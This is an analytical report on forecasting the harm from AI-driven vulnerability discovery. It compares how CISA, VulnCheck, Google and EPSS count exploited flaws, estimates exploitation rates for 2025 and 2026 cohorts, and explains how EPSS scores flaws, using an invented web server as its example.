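# From vulnerabilities found to vulnerabilities exploited: forecasting real-world harm from AI vulnerability discovery

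## What happens between finding a flaw and being harmed by it

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another person's files or running commands on a company's computer. Security researchers look for flaws to get them fixed, while criminals and spies look for them to break in. AI systems now find them in large numbers. The Next Web reported that Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 in July 2025. It also reported that Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622, a surge that Microsoft attributed to AI.

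A flaw does no damage unless someone uses it, and attackers use few flaws. *AI Hype vs. Reality*, an analysis by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, counts 446 flaws that attackers actively used in 2025, a year when nearly 50,000 were disclosed. A forecast of the harm from AI discovery has to account for why attackers use so few of the flaws that are found.

### From discovery to publication

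An invented example illustrates each step from finding a flaw to being harmed by it. A small company makes and sells Lantern, a web server, which is the program that sends a site's pages to visitors. Visitors can upload a profile photo. Lantern should accept only images, but it checks only the ending of the file's name, and a carefully chosen name gets past this check. A stranger can therefore upload a small program and run it on the server.

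A researcher has an AI system read Lantern's code, and the system flags the upload check. This is a finding, a suspected flaw that nobody has confirmed yet. To confirm it, the researcher installs Lantern on a spare machine and writes a few lines of code that upload a harmless file and run it. That code is a proof of concept, which shows that the flaw can be exploited.

Many findings are ruled out at this point. The suspicious code may be unreachable from outside, or a later check may catch the bad file. Other findings describe real behaviour that does not count as a flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a condition with no effect on security should not count, and neither should the possibility of overwhelming a server with traffic.

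The researcher then reports the flaw to Lantern's maker. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a guide from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, divides the handling of a flaw into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, when the people who run the software install the fix. A coordinator can step in between the researcher and the maker. The phases can happen out of order or repeat. In CERT/CC's example, each recipient of a report has to validate it again. A finding that a machine produced in minutes can therefore take several people a day each to validate.

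Those people are scarce. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a post by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, summarises a mid-year forecast from FIRST, the international association of security response teams. The post places the bottleneck at triage, validation and response, where human capacity is limited. A report on Lantern may wait behind a hundred others, or reach a company that no longer employs anyone who knows the upload code.

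If the maker accepts the report, its programmers write and test a fix while the researcher usually keeps the flaw secret. The CVE Program lists this kind of embargo as a common element of disclosure policies but does not require one. When the fix is ready, the maker announces the flaw and publishes a CVE record, a numbered public entry with a description and at least one reference. An organisation authorised by the programme, often the software's own maker, assigns the number.

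CVE counts include only the flaws that people chose to record, and some flaws are never recorded. A software maker can fix a flaw without announcing it. According to APNIC's summary, FIRST's forecasters also expect many small flaws in throwaway applications that AI writes on demand to stay out of public registries.

Publishing the update protects nobody until the people who run Lantern install it. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see where the mistake was.

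### From publication to harm

An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a flaw. The researcher's proof of concept worked once, on one machine set up for the purpose. An attacker wants something that works across the internet, on the versions of Lantern that people run, without crashing the server and drawing attention. Recorded Future says attackers choose flaws for their reach, reliability and return on investment, and most flaws offer too little of at least one. Exploiting a flaw may require a password the attacker lacks, or the flaw may affect a product with only forty users.

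Few flaws used to get public exploit code. Householder and colleagues found it for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs, about 4%, in older work summarised in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026). By contrast, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploits and exploitation, tracked more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, roughly a fifth of that year's disclosures. The two datasets differ, so the comparison is loose. VulnCheck also associates much of the recent growth with AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which do not work, so public code has become a weaker sign that a flaw is ready for use.

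Exploitation in the wild is the use of a flaw, or an attempt to use it, against real systems without permission. *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes attempts that fail because the target was not vulnerable, and attempts against honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to attract attacks. It excludes scanning, security research and the publication of a proof of concept. A flaw can therefore be counted as exploited even if it has no victims. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy traced the dates in their own database back to the original records and found that one collector had mistakenly logged the publication of exploits as exploitation. This error accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement.

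Even a good exploit is useful only if the attacker can reach a vulnerable target. A Lantern server is open to attack if strangers can connect to it and its owner has left photo uploads on and not yet installed the fix. An attacker who scans the internet might find thousands of such servers or almost none.

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available, and an n-day is one they exploit after the fix or the disclosure is public. Google's threat intelligence group counted 90 zero-days for 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). Zero-days take a different route from the one described above. If a criminal had found the Lantern flaw first, there would have been no report, embargo or CVE until somebody noticed the break-ins.

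In a study that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also summarise, Bilge and Dumitraş searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. Once the flaws became public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Attacks before disclosure, known as zero-day attacks, tend to be few and careful, while many more attackers exploit a flaw after it is published. Forecasters have to account for both kinds of attack, because AI could increase either one without the other.

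Attackers who get into a server still have to act before anyone is harmed, and what they do depends on who they are. Charrier and colleagues attributed zero-days to state espionage groups, to companies that sell spyware to governments and other clients, and, in nine cases in 2025, to groups that were probably or certainly after money. In one of their cases, attackers exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, software in which large organisations keep business records, as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch existed, and suspicious activity went back to 10 July. In late September, more than two months after the earliest suspicious activity, executives at numerous organisations began to receive emails from someone who claimed to have stolen their data and wanted payment.

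Most intrusions are less ambitious. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from VulnCheck, describes attackers who broke into Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. They collected passwords and access keys, installed software to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and tried to move on to neighbouring machines. An intruder on the Lantern server might find a customer database worth stealing, or only a hobbyist's holiday pictures. A ransom gang would need to reach something the owner cannot do without, and even then a recent backup could let the owner recover without paying.

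### How bad, how likely, already seen

People often confuse CVSS with EPSS. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, gives a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* contrasts a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 that nobody will ever exploit with one scored 7.2 that attackers are exploiting now. A defender who sorts by severity alone would deal with the 9.8 first, even though the 7.2 is more urgent.

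A known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that somebody has already seen attackers use. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, usually an update. VulnCheck keeps a larger catalogue. Of 61 flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2026 against machines that VulnCheck leaves vulnerable on purpose, Garrity found only 12 in CISA's catalogue. A missing entry is therefore poor evidence that a flaw is safe.

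For Lantern, the CVSS score would be high from the first day because a stranger can run code on the server. The EPSS estimate could change daily as signs of attacker interest came in. The KEV entry would come last, after someone noticed and reported an attack. None of the three measures damage. CISA (2026) in effect acknowledged that one measure is not enough when it issued new patching rules to US federal agencies in June. The rules set urgency by KEV status, the system's exposure, how easily the attack can be automated, and what the attacker would gain.

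### The forecasting problem

AI discovery raises the number of findings that enter at the start. The number of victims depends on every later stage as well, and for flaws that become public a rough version of the relation is

victims = findings × share confirmed and published × share exploited × victims per exploited flaw.

In an invented example, 10,000 findings lead to 2,000 published CVEs (20%), attackers exploit 20 of those (1%), and each exploited CVE has 50 victims, for an estimated total of 1,000 victims. If AI doubles the findings to 20,000 but the people who check reports can still get only 2,000 flaws published, the published share drops to 10% and the estimate stays at 1,000. If AI instead helps attackers write exploits, and the exploited share rises from 1% to 3%, the estimate triples to 3,000 without any additional findings.

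The terms also affect each other. A flood of reports can delay repairs and leave systems vulnerable for longer, while AI that writes fixes would speed repairs up. The formula doesn't cover zero-days that attackers find and keep to themselves, so these need a separate estimate.

Public debate tends to focus on the largest number. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its AI-assisted discovery programme. By mid-2026, Garrity could trace 126 published CVEs and one case of exploitation to those findings. People with accurate facts will therefore hold very different views of the danger, depending on whether they start from the findings or the exploitation.

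### Two opposed expectations

Many people expect a flood of AI-found flaws to bring a flood of attacks, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports has been nicknamed the "vulnpocalypse". Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* emphasizes AI's growing ability to exploit flaws as well as find them, because that gives unskilled attackers powers far beyond their own understanding. People who could never have written the Lantern exploit could have AI write it for them. Charrier and colleagues likewise expected attackers to use AI in 2026 to speed up reconnaissance, discovery and exploit development, with defenders gaining from similar tools. Speed matters because owners install fixes slowly, so an exploit that arrives a day after the patch works on far more servers than one that arrives after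 three months.

The opposing view is that attackers' needs determine how many attacks occur, however many flaws are found. Michael Roytman, a specialist in predicting exploitation, argues in an article reposted on longform.social that if exploitation were easy, attackers would already be exploiting all of the previous year's 50,000 flaws. He says they instead concentrate on a small set that is proven, scalable and valuable. On this view, a ransom gang with three good ways into company networks has little use for three hundred more, because it is short of staff to run the intrusions and of victims who will pay. APNIC reports that FIRST's forecasters expected about 66,000 CVEs in 2026, more than 46% above their original forecast, but saw the number with confirmed exploitation or a high predicted chance of it stay largely flat.

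Roytman's argument is strong against the claim that supply alone will produce attacks, since attackers already have more flaws than they use. It is weaker against the claim about skill, because attackers may ignore most flaws on account of the two weeks an expert needs to build an exploit. If AI cuts that to an hour, some of those flaws become worth exploiting. How many depends on whether attackers were limited by labour or by demand, which could differ between a spy agency and a gang that mines cryptocurrency.

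In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin takes a position between the two, with different forecasts for the short and long term. Attackers and defenders have each searched only a small part of the world's software, so the flaws defenders fix are seldom ones that attackers have already found. Thorough AI searches should change that and eventually favour defence, but Chauvin expects a bumpy 2026 and 2027 because patches reach running systems slowly.

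Early figures tend to support the view that demand sets the level of exploitation. Garrity counted 45% more published CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, and 10% more newly listed exploited flaws. He considers it too early to say whether exploitation will catch up, since attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after its publication.

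## Measuring how many disclosed flaws are exploited

Published counts of how many flaws attackers exploit in a month range from about 18, from Google, to about 12,000, from the sensor data behind EPSS. The two sources count different events, so the estimated share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit depends first on which source is used for the numerator. It also depends on which CVEs are included in the denominator and how long attackers have had to exploit them.

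### Four ways to count an exploited flaw

CISA's catalogue has the most explicit rules. A flaw must have a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and a remedy. Beardsley, who once ran the catalogue at CISA, adds in *KEVology*, an analysis for the security company runZero, that the flaw must also matter to US federal civilian interests. Those interests include critical infrastructure and some systems of allied governments, but plenty of software still falls outside them. For example, CISA might never list a flaw in a photo-gallery plugin popular with hobbyists, even if attackers exploited it every day.

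The remedy condition also keeps some serious flaws off the list. Beardsley's example is CVE-2022-21894, a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, which was still unlisted in early 2026. CISA has no simple fix it could order every agency to apply, although the US National Security Agency has published a guide to reducing the risk.

CISA counts failed attempts at exploitation, but it is cautious about evidence. According to CISA's *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, its analysts want a credible source, such as a known industry partner, a trusted researcher or another government body. They often struggle to find one because even the software's maker may not be tracking attacks. Cyble's *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Surged 20% in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew at least one entry in 2025, for a flaw in the security tool Velociraptor, after deciding that the evidence was too weak. Mistaken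 listings are expensive because each listing sets off work at more than 100 federal agencies, which Beardsley estimates costs, in effect, a million dollars. The catalogue is short mostly because CISA needs a credible source for each attack and lists only certain software.

VulnCheck drops the conditions about remedy and federal relevance and draws on many more observers. It listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and Garrity found that 79 organisations had been first to report at least one of them. Patchstack, which protects WordPress websites, was first to report 70, CrowdSec, which pools attack logs from its users' servers, 64, and CISA 19. For 2025, *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws in the products of 518 vendors, compared with CISA's 245 flaws from 99 vendors.

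The drawback is that VulnCheck's total depends on its feeds, so a new feed can raise the count without any change in what attackers do. CrowdSec became a source in 2025 and grew quickly. That October, VulnCheck also began adding evidence from machines it leaves vulnerable on purpose.

Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives its totals as 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, according to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Zero-days made up about eight of the 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025. Google based its separate count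 of zero-days on its own research and on public reports that it considered reliable but could not always confirm. The monthly totals probably rest on similar evidence. VulnCheck's list for 2025 consists mostly of flaws that attackers first used after publication, so Google's count evidently leaves out a great deal of routine attack traffic.

EPSS needs much more evidence because its makers train a statistical model on it. They collect records from sensors, which are systems that watch network traffic or individual computers and log anything matching a known attack. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which accompanied the release of the model's fourth version in March 2025, reports activity against around 12,000 CVEs every month. That version also added malware detections and alerts from individual machines. Sensors only recognise attacks for which somebody has written a detection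 rule, and they only cover networks whose owners share the data, so they will probably miss a spy who uses an unknown flaw against a single ministry.

| Source | What puts a flaw on the count | Monthly average, 2025 | Monthly average, 2026 | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Credible evidence, a remedy and federal relevance | 20 new flaws | 30 new flaws (to 27 November) | Consumer and niche software; flaws without a remedy |
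| VulnCheck | Evidence from any of its many sources | 74 new flaws | 83 new flaws (January to June) | Attacks that no feed covers; growth caused by new feeds |
| Google | Its own investigations and reports it trusts | 10.5 flaws | 18 flaws (January to August) | Routine attacks on small products |
| EPSS data | A sensor log that matches the flaw | about 12,000 flaws active (March 2025) | no comparable figure | Quiet attacks; flaws without a detection rule |

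Other lists vary just as much. GCVE's comparison page, *KEV catalogs*, shows 17 entries for CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, 32 for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and 2,514 for a service named KEVIntel.

### How one attack produces four different totals

Suppose criminals learn to exploit Lantern, the invented web server with the faulty photo upload. They use a network of hijacked machines to send the malicious file to a million internet addresses. Only 300 of those addresses run Lantern, and only 40 of the 300 still lack the fix. The other 999,960 attempts fail, but sensors across the internet log them.

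The EPSS data would show activity for the Lantern flaw that month. If the hijacked machines kept sending the file for a year, the flaw would be counted once in each of the twelve monthly totals. VulnCheck would list the flaw once, as soon as a feed such as CrowdSec reported the traffic. CISA might never list it if no federal agency or power company uses Lantern. Google would count it only if its own investigators, or a report they trusted, connected the flaw to an attack.

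Much of the gap between 12,000 and the other figures arises because the 12,000 include old flaws that automated attacks have been trying for years, while VulnCheck's 83 a month are flaws that nobody had previously seen attackers use. A fairer comparison is with the total number of entries in CISA's catalogue, which had reached 1,814 by early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. The remaining gap of more than six to one reflects the difference between logging an attempt and having an analyst confirm one.

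None of the four is a count of break-ins, though Google's is probably the closest. Even a CISA listing gives little information about how an attacker would use the flaw. Beardsley checked all 1,488 entries in the catalogue in mid-January 2026 and found that only 483, or 32%, let a stranger take over a machine across a network with no password and no action by the victim. Many of the others work only if the victim opens something or the attacker already has access.

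For 2025, the estimated share of disclosed flaws that are exploited varies by a factor of seven depending on which list of exploited flaws is used. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* puts the number of CVEs published that year at 48,196. Google's 127 exploited flaws equal 0.26% of that total, CISA's 245 equal 0.5%, Recorded Future's 446 equal 0.9%, and VulnCheck's 884 equal 1.8%.

### Two rates that look alike

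VulnCheck's 1.8% invites a misreading, that attackers exploited 1.8% of the flaws published in 2025. They did not, because many of the 884 flaws were older. The figure is a period ratio:

period ratio = flaws first seen exploited in a period, whatever their age ÷ CVEs published in that period.

VulnCheck counted 422 of the 884 as flaws published in 2025 itself. Dividing these by the year's publications gives a cohort exploitation rate, which follows one group of CVEs for a stated time:

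cohort exploitation rate = CVEs published in a period and exploited within a stated time ÷ CVEs published in that period.

With follow-up to the end of the year, the rate for 2025 is 422 ÷ 48,196, or 0.9%. The two rates differ by a factor of two, although both come from the same list and the same year.

A period ratio is easy to compute and available immediately. It works reasonably well while publication is steady, but it is misleading when publication jumps. If software makers publish twice as many CVEs this half-year as last, and attackers carry on as before, mostly using flaws from earlier years, the ratio halves. Yet nobody is safer, and it is too early to know what attackers will do with the new flaws. Garrity's period ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. The number of newly exploited flaws was rising over that time, but the ratio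 fell because the number of published CVEs grew faster.

A cohort rate is useful to forecasters because they usually want to know how many of a given set of new flaws attackers will use. Its weakness is censoring. Recent flaws have had less time to be exploited or noticed, so a young cohort may have a low rate only for that reason. A flaw published on 2 January 2025 had almost a year to join the 422, while one published on 30 December had two days.

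Details about known attacks also arrive late. At the start of January 2026, Cyble counted 24 flaws used by ransomware gangs among those CISA had added to its catalogue in 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), which analysed the catalogue as it stood on 30 November 2026, counted 29, even though it covered slightly less of 2025. CISA therefore seems to have marked at least five of them as used by ransomware gangs only after the year had ended.

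### Correcting a young cohort

The usual correction for censoring is to assume that exploitation of new flaws will follow the same timing as exploitation of older ones. If 40% of exploited flaws are normally observed being exploited within a month of publication, and a new group of CVEs has 100 exploited flaws after a month, then the total should eventually reach about 250.

VulnCheck's figures are detailed enough to attempt this measurement. Garrity sorted the flaws first seen exploited in 2025 by how long they had been public when exploitation was first seen. Of the 882 flaws with a publication date (two had none), attackers had exploited 254 on or before the day of publication and another 80 within 31 days after it. In total, 334 (38%) had been exploited by the end of their first month.

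The correction applies to the CVEs published in the first half of 2026. There were about 35,400 of them, calculated by dividing the 495 exploited flaws by the period ratio of 1.4%. Roughly 200 of these CVEs were on VulnCheck's list within 31 days of publication. If those 200 are also 38% of the eventual total, the rest of the table can be calculated in proportion.

| Time since publication | Exploited flaws in the 2025 pattern, cumulative | Share of the pattern | Estimate for the early 2026 cohort | Share of its 35,400 CVEs |
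|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 334 | 38% | 200 (observed) | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 562 | 64% | 337 | 1.0% |
| 2 years | 654 | 74% | 392 | 1.1% |
| 4 years | 771 | 87% | 462 | 1.3% |
| No limit | 882 | 100% | 528 | 1.5% |

By this estimate, attackers will eventually exploit about 1.5% of the flaws published in early 2026, about 2.5 times the share known to be exploited after a month. If we replace the 2025 timing pattern with the timing of flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026, the final total falls only from 528 to about 522.

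That agreement is only weak evidence that the method is right, because both patterns share its assumptions. The pattern comes from one year's exploited flaws of all ages, and the older ones date from years with far fewer CVEs. If late exploitation grows in proportion to the number of CVEs disclosed in a year, the table understates it. However, "first seen" can mean that a new sensor picked up an attack that had been going on since 2019. Such cases make exploitation look slower than it is and inflate the estimate.

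AI could push the final total below or above 528. If it mainly helps attackers move sooner, 200 early cases could be half of the eventual total, which would then be only 400. If it makes thousands of neglected old flaws easy to exploit, the total could be well above 528. A forecaster might reasonably use a central estimate of 1% for the share of disclosed flaws exploited within a year, as recorded on VulnCheck's list, with a range of perhaps 0.7% to 1.5%.

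*Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020), the study from which EPSS grew, found evidence of exploitation for a higher share, about 5% of the CVEs published between 2009 and 2018. That evidence came largely from sensor logs and malware records, so the figure is better compared with the EPSS data than with a catalogue. The 12,000 CVEs with activity in a month were also about 5% of the roughly 239,000 that had a severity score at the time. The share ever attacked must be higher, since this figure covers only a single month. But EPSS was drawing on many more sensors by then, so the difference from the 2020 study does not show that attackers became more active.

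The academic figure of 5% and the catalogue figures of 1% to 2% are therefore compatible. A forecast that a flaw "will be exploited" should start from the higher base rate if a sensor log counts as evidence. If only an entry in CISA's catalogue counts, the forecast should start well below 1%.

### What happened in 2026

Disclosure accelerated through 2026. Google counted 5,045 new CVEs in January and 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), in The Record, reports CISA's figure of more than 67,000 by late September and a projection of 96,000 for the full year. The September figure already exceeded FIRST's mid-year forecast for the full-year total.

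Exploitation also rose, though the size of the increase depends on which list is used. In addition to VulnCheck's half-year comparison, Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports one by Cisco Talos. Talos found that additions to CISA's catalogue had risen 37% from the year before, while CVEs had risen 105%. Google's 141 exploited flaws were one in 431 of those disclosed, which implies about 7,600 disclosures a month, compared with roughly 4,000 a month in 2025 by Talos' count.

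| List and comparison | CVEs | Exploited flaws | Rise in exploited flaws for each 10% rise in CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous half-year | +45% | +10% | 2.2% |
| CISA's catalogue, as Talos compared it with a year earlier | +105% | +37% | 3.5% |
| Google, monthly average for January to August 2026 against 2025 | about +90% | about +67% | 7.4% |

Exploitation grew more slowly than disclosure in all three comparisons, but the gap is wide in VulnCheck's data and fairly narrow in Google's. Timing explains some of the difference, because VulnCheck's data stop at the end of June, before the months with more than 10,000 disclosures.

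CISA's own catalogue now runs well beyond that. KBY Technologies counted 324 additions between 1 January and 27 November 2026, up 45% from 224 in the same period of 2025. There were 245 additions in all of 2025. Additions had been flat in the previous two years, at 187 in 2023 and 185 in 2024, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* (2026).

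Most of the increase in 2026 came after July. CISA had added 172 flaws by the end of July, only 13% more than the 152 of a year earlier. From August to 27 November it added another 152, more than double the 72 added in the same period of 2025. The total at the end of September was 246, compared with the 183 that Cisco Talos' *Trick, treat, repeat* (2025) gives for the same point in 2025. That is an increase of 34%, close to Talos' published 37%. By 27 November the increase had reached 45%. The first half of 2026 was therefore too little evidence to conclude that exploitation does not follow disclosure.

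The additions were also newer. KBY Technologies found that 231 of the 324 (71%) had 2026 CVE numbers. In 2025, by Talos' count, 94 of 241 additions had numbers from 2024 or earlier, so the other 147 (61%) had 2025 numbers. These counts give a rough estimate of the share of each year's CVEs that CISA added to its list in the same year. In 2025 it was 147 of 48,196, or 0.31%. If the projection of 96,000 CVEs for 2026 is right, about 86,000 had been published by 27 November 2026, and CISA had added 231 of them, or 0.27%.

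Google's figures show nearly the same decline, from 0.26% to 0.23%. On both lists, the share of new flaws that attackers exploited fell by only about an eighth while the number of new flaws almost doubled. This supports the reassuring view less strongly than VulnCheck's half-year comparison does. Both declines are approximate, because the year in a CVE number does not always match the year of publication, and Google's 2026 flaws had been public for less time than its 2025 flaws.

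A count of distinct flaws can also miss a change in how dangerous they are. Google's analysts, who rate each flaw for risk on their own scale, counted 28 exploited flaws rated high-risk in all of 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a fourfold rise in the monthly average. Greig quotes one of the analysts, who expects attackers to exploit such flaws reliably and, typically, widely. If the ratings are consistent from year to year, harm could have grown much faster than the total count, which rose 67%.

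### Why exploited flaws grew more slowly than CVEs

The obvious possible explanation is the delay between publication and attack. VulnCheck's 31-day figures partly test this, because they give each cohort about the same time. Garrity compares the roughly 200 early cases of 2026 with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. These must be half-year numbers, because the lag table has 334 such cases for all of 2025. Almost 50% more CVEs were published in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but attackers exploited about the same number within a month, so the early rate fell from roughly 0.8% to 0.6%. Delay cannot explain that fall unless attackers had become slower to start, and other figures from Garrity suggest that exploitation has become faster.

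Delay may still explain part of the autumn rise in CISA's list, as flaws published in the spring and summer reached it. The continuing growth in disclosure would also have raised the list. Separating the two effects would require sorting the autumn additions by month of publication.

The limits of detection are harder to test because nobody can count undetected attacks. VulnCheck's deliberately vulnerable machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about one in eight. Running such a machine for every product with a new flaw would be a huge job, and it grows with the number of CVEs. If AI finds flaws in obscure software faster than anyone can set up sensors, attacks on that software will go unrecorded and the measured exploitation rate will fall.

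Better detection produces the opposite error. The 10% rise in VulnCheck's total amounts to about 45 flaws, fewer than the 64 that CrowdSec alone was first to report, so one productive new feed could account for the whole increase. A rule change may also have raised CISA's autumn total. Its June 2026 directive replaced an older one that had set deadlines for every listed flaw, and ExecutiveGov (2026) describes KEV status under the new rules as one of four criteria for urgency. If a listing now creates less work for agencies, CISA may be more willing to add flaws. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but also with a real increase in attacks.

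Another possibility is that the new CVEs are minor flaws that no attacker would want, which increase only the denominator. In partial support of this, Greig reports that a handful of vendors, including the router maker Totolink, accounted for many of the year's disclosures. Assigning CVE numbers to more flaws can also raise the numerator, the count of exploited CVEs. Garrity links the growth in exploited CVEs since 2024 to WordPress plugins, after three security firms began assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale. Attackers may have used such flaws for years, but a flaw without a number could not appear in the count. VulnCheck itself published the CVE records for 81 of the 884 exploited flaws of 2025.

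Microsoft's products are a useful test of this explanation because they are among the most heavily attacked software in the world. By Talos' count, Microsoft averaged about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, then published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws when Microsoft released the updates. From January to 27 November 2026, CISA added 41 Microsoft flaws to its list of exploited flaws, compared with 38 in the same period of 2025. Disclosure had risen roughly tenfold, with almost no rise in known exploitation. Many of the extra flaws may be minor, but Microsoft rated 85 of the October flaws critical. Most of the surge was also only weeks or months old, so known exploitation could still rise.

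Talos gives an explanation similar to Roytman's, that attackers need only a limited stock of working flaws, which they reuse against many organisations. The Microsoft figures fit this explanation, and so do the ransomware figures in CISA's catalogue. CISA has marked 28 of the 2026 additions as used in ransomware attacks, compared with 29 a year earlier. The 2026 count is low relative to the earlier one because CISA has had an extra year to mark the older flaws, but the figures show no sign that ransomware gangs doubled their stock of flaws when disclosure doubled.

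Demand has not been constant everywhere, however. CISA's additions for Cisco products rose from 7 to 22, and the number of vendors with at least one new entry rose from 92 to 123. Google's total grew by two-thirds. If attackers wanted only a fixed number of flaws, these figures should not have risen, unless better detection accounts for the entire increase. More plausibly, some attackers, such as the ransomware gangs, already had as many flaws as they could use, while others took up new ones as they became available. A forecast that holds the exploited count flat would therefore be too optimistic, and one that raises it in full proportion to CVEs would overshoot every series published so far. The 2026 data support between a fifth and three-quarters of proportional growth, and the higher end deserves more weight than it did in July because the figures for August to November cover the surge.

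## Estimating which flaws will be exploited

A forecast that gives every new flaw the same 1% chance of exploitation leaves out much public information. For example, attackers are more likely to use a flaw that lets a stranger take over a popular server than one that crashes an obscure image viewer. EPSS uses such information to estimate a probability of exploitation for each CVE. FIRST, the association of security response teams, publishes the scores, and the company Empirical Security builds the model and sells support for it. Most published measurements of the model's accuracy come from its developers.

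### From evidence to a daily probability

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which used 1,477 inputs for each CVE. Many concern the flaw itself, such as the maker of the software, the type of mistake, the components of the CVSS score, and whether the description contains phrases like "remote attacker". Others measure how much attention the flaw has received, such as the number of references in the CVE record, mentions on Twitter, and exploit code on GitHub or in Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits.

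The model also needs data on attempts to exploit earlier flaws. Four organisations supplied sensor records, which the developers reduced to a yes or no for each CVE on each day. A yes means somebody tried to exploit the flaw, even if the attempt failed. The records from July 2016 to December 2022 contained 6.4 million yeses, spread over 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of all CVEs published by then.

The training software then builds a series of decision trees to find combinations of inputs that tended to precede attacks. One tree might split flaws by whether public exploit code exists, split each group again by whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and give each resulting group an estimate. Each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. For their main test, the developers trained the model on data from November 2021 to October 2022. They then scored every CVE as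 it stood on 1 December 2022 and compared the scores with attacks over the next 30 days.

After training, the trees stay fixed until the developers update the model, but EPSS recalculates the scores every day because the inputs keep changing. The flaw in Lantern, the invented web server, might start at 0.5%. If somebody posts a working exploit two weeks later, the score might rise to 10%, even if nobody has attacked a Lantern server yet.

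To estimate how many flaws will be exploited, forecasters need calibrated probabilities, meaning that attackers exploit about 10% of the flaws scored at 10%. Jacobs and colleagues found that EPSS scores closely matched outcomes. They also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the score is low largely due to the rarity of exploitation. Only about 4% of CVEs had recorded attacks that month, so a forecaster who gave every flaw a 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS still did well, reducing that error by nearly 60%.

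Calibration also depends on what the sensors can detect. In a critique published by CERT/CC (2022), a member of the EPSS interest group estimated that only about a tenth of CVEs had a detection rule. The rest could never be counted as exploited in the data, even if attackers exploited them.

### New, unpublished and already exploited flaws

EPSS has the least information about a flaw on the day it becomes public, so its early scores can understate the risk. In version 3, the most influential category of input was published exploit code, and the most influential single input was the number of references. A new CVE usually has no exploit code and few references. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) gives the example of CVE-2025-68613, which appeared on 19 December 2025. Its EPSS score was 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after 30 days, and CISA listed it as exploited in March 2026.

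Some scores arrive too late to be useful. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Koscinski and colleagues in which more than 22% of exploited flaws had no EPSS score before they were exploited. Only 19.9% of the exploited flaws ever scored above 50%. This second figure can be consistent with accurate scores, because there are so many low-scoring flaws that attackers will exploit some of them. If 100,000 flaws each have a correct score of 0.5%, we would expect attackers to exploit about 500 of them.

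EPSS doesn't score flaws without a CVE number. Version 1 could, because anyone could type the 16 facts it needed into a spreadsheet. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that version 2 lost this ability in exchange for a more complex model. The CERT/CC critique argued that EPSS is therefore of little use to software makers, who mostly have to rank flaws before publication. The developers reply in FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* that others have asked for such scores too, and they ask anyone with a use for them to get in touch. AI discovery has made the gap more important because few AI findings had led to published CVEs by mid-2026, as Garrity found with Project Glasswing.

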